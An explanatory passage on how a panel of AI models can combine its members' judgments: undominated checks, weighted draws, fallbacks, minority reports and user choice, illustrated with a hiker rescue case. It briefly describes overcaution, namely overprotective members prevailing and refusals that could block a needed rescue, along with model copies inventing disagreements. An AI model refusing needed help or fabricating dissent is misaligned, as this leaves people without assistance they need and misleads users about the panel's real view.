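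Whatever rule the panel uses, it can check the result before accepting it. Each member privately compares the panel's answer with every alternative on the list. If all the members prefer the same alternative, the panel switches to it and checks again. As long as the members' preferences are consistent and the panel measures them correctly, this always ends with an undominated answer, meaning that the list contains no alternative that every member prefers. With three members, three alternatives and 11 repetitions of each comparison, one round of checking takes 99 comparisons. Asking only once would take nine, but noise in the members' responses would then cause the panel to abandon many sensible compromises.

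Kaesberg and colleagues tried a looser check, in which members could reject the final answer and write a new one. The check didn't improve accuracy, and on the reasoning tests it made about 3% of answers worse. Members were also less likely to object when they could see the discussion, which is a reason to hide it during the check. This experiment doesn't show whether comparing fixed options would work better.

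A panel can avoid both compromise and majority rule by drawing one member's favourite at random, with each answer's chance proportional to its support. Delegates in Bostrom's moral parliament expect decisions to be made in much this way. Members then have no reason to misreport their favourites, and the answer is always somebody's first choice. But every member may prefer a compromise to the draw, as both members of Panel A do when they value P at 6. One reckless member of a three-member panel would also decide a third of the cases.

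The same draw can serve as a neutral fallback for a panel that bargains. If disagreement leads to a fair draw, neither member gains by holding out for a refusal. They will accept P only if both prefer it to the draw, so the fallback applies the coin-toss test automatically. However, the developer must be willing to carry out the draw, which may happen often if members are stubborn.

Reporting the split at least tells the user that the members disagreed. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, gave four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash different roles, such as challenging proposals or combining them. Every session ended with a record of the decision, the unresolved objections and the conditions for reopening the question, and 98% included a minority report. In the 51% of sessions where the copies didn't converge, a series of tie-breaking rules determined the winner.

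The panel that produced this record used about 62 times as much text as a single model and scored lower for quality, at 8.24 out of 10 against 8.84. It did best on tasks that required combining partial information, scoring 9.56 against the single model's 9.25. On routine tasks it scored 5.39 against 7.88, partly because the copies invented disagreements. A minority report may therefore reflect the role the developer assigned rather than the member's own preference. Publishing the members' solo rankings would take less text and be harder to misread.

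A split vote can also be a sign that the panel's answer is wrong. On one of Kohli's tasks, the panel's accuracy fell from about 91% when the judges were unanimous to 63% when any of them dissented. But a vote of eight to one doesn't mean the answer has an 89% chance of being right.

The last remedy is to let the user choose, which suits the winter crossing because the hiker's own life is at risk. But showing the hiker F, P and D side by side hands over the full route, so the panel has in effect chosen F. The panel also can't ask a hiker who has missed a check-in and isn't answering.

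### Why no rule removes every problem

Each remedy leaves at least one of the earlier failures open.

| Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Show the real solo choices | Members follow a mistaken majority |
| Choose only among members' proposals | An extreme or overprotective member gets its way |
| Vote on whole packages | A small group wins, or majorities go round in a circle |
| Final check against every alternative | Members agree for contradictory reasons |
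| Draw weighted by support | Every member would have preferred a compromise |
| Neutral fallback | Members trade votes in ways that hurt them all |
| Report the split | The decision itself is still dominated |
| Let the user choose | The choice harms other people |

Fixing one failure can also cause another. When the earlier panel voted on each condition, its findings required a full answer, which all three members opposed. A final check would change that answer to a refusal, but the refusal would contradict the panel's findings. The impossibility theorems on averaging and on voting show that such conflicts are not limited to this example.

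The rescue panel has the opposite problem. A final check would stop it from sending an alert that both members oppose, but their reasons conflict, and the hiker may need the rescue. Before acting on a unanimous refusal in a case this serious, the panel should compare the members' reasons as well as their rankings.
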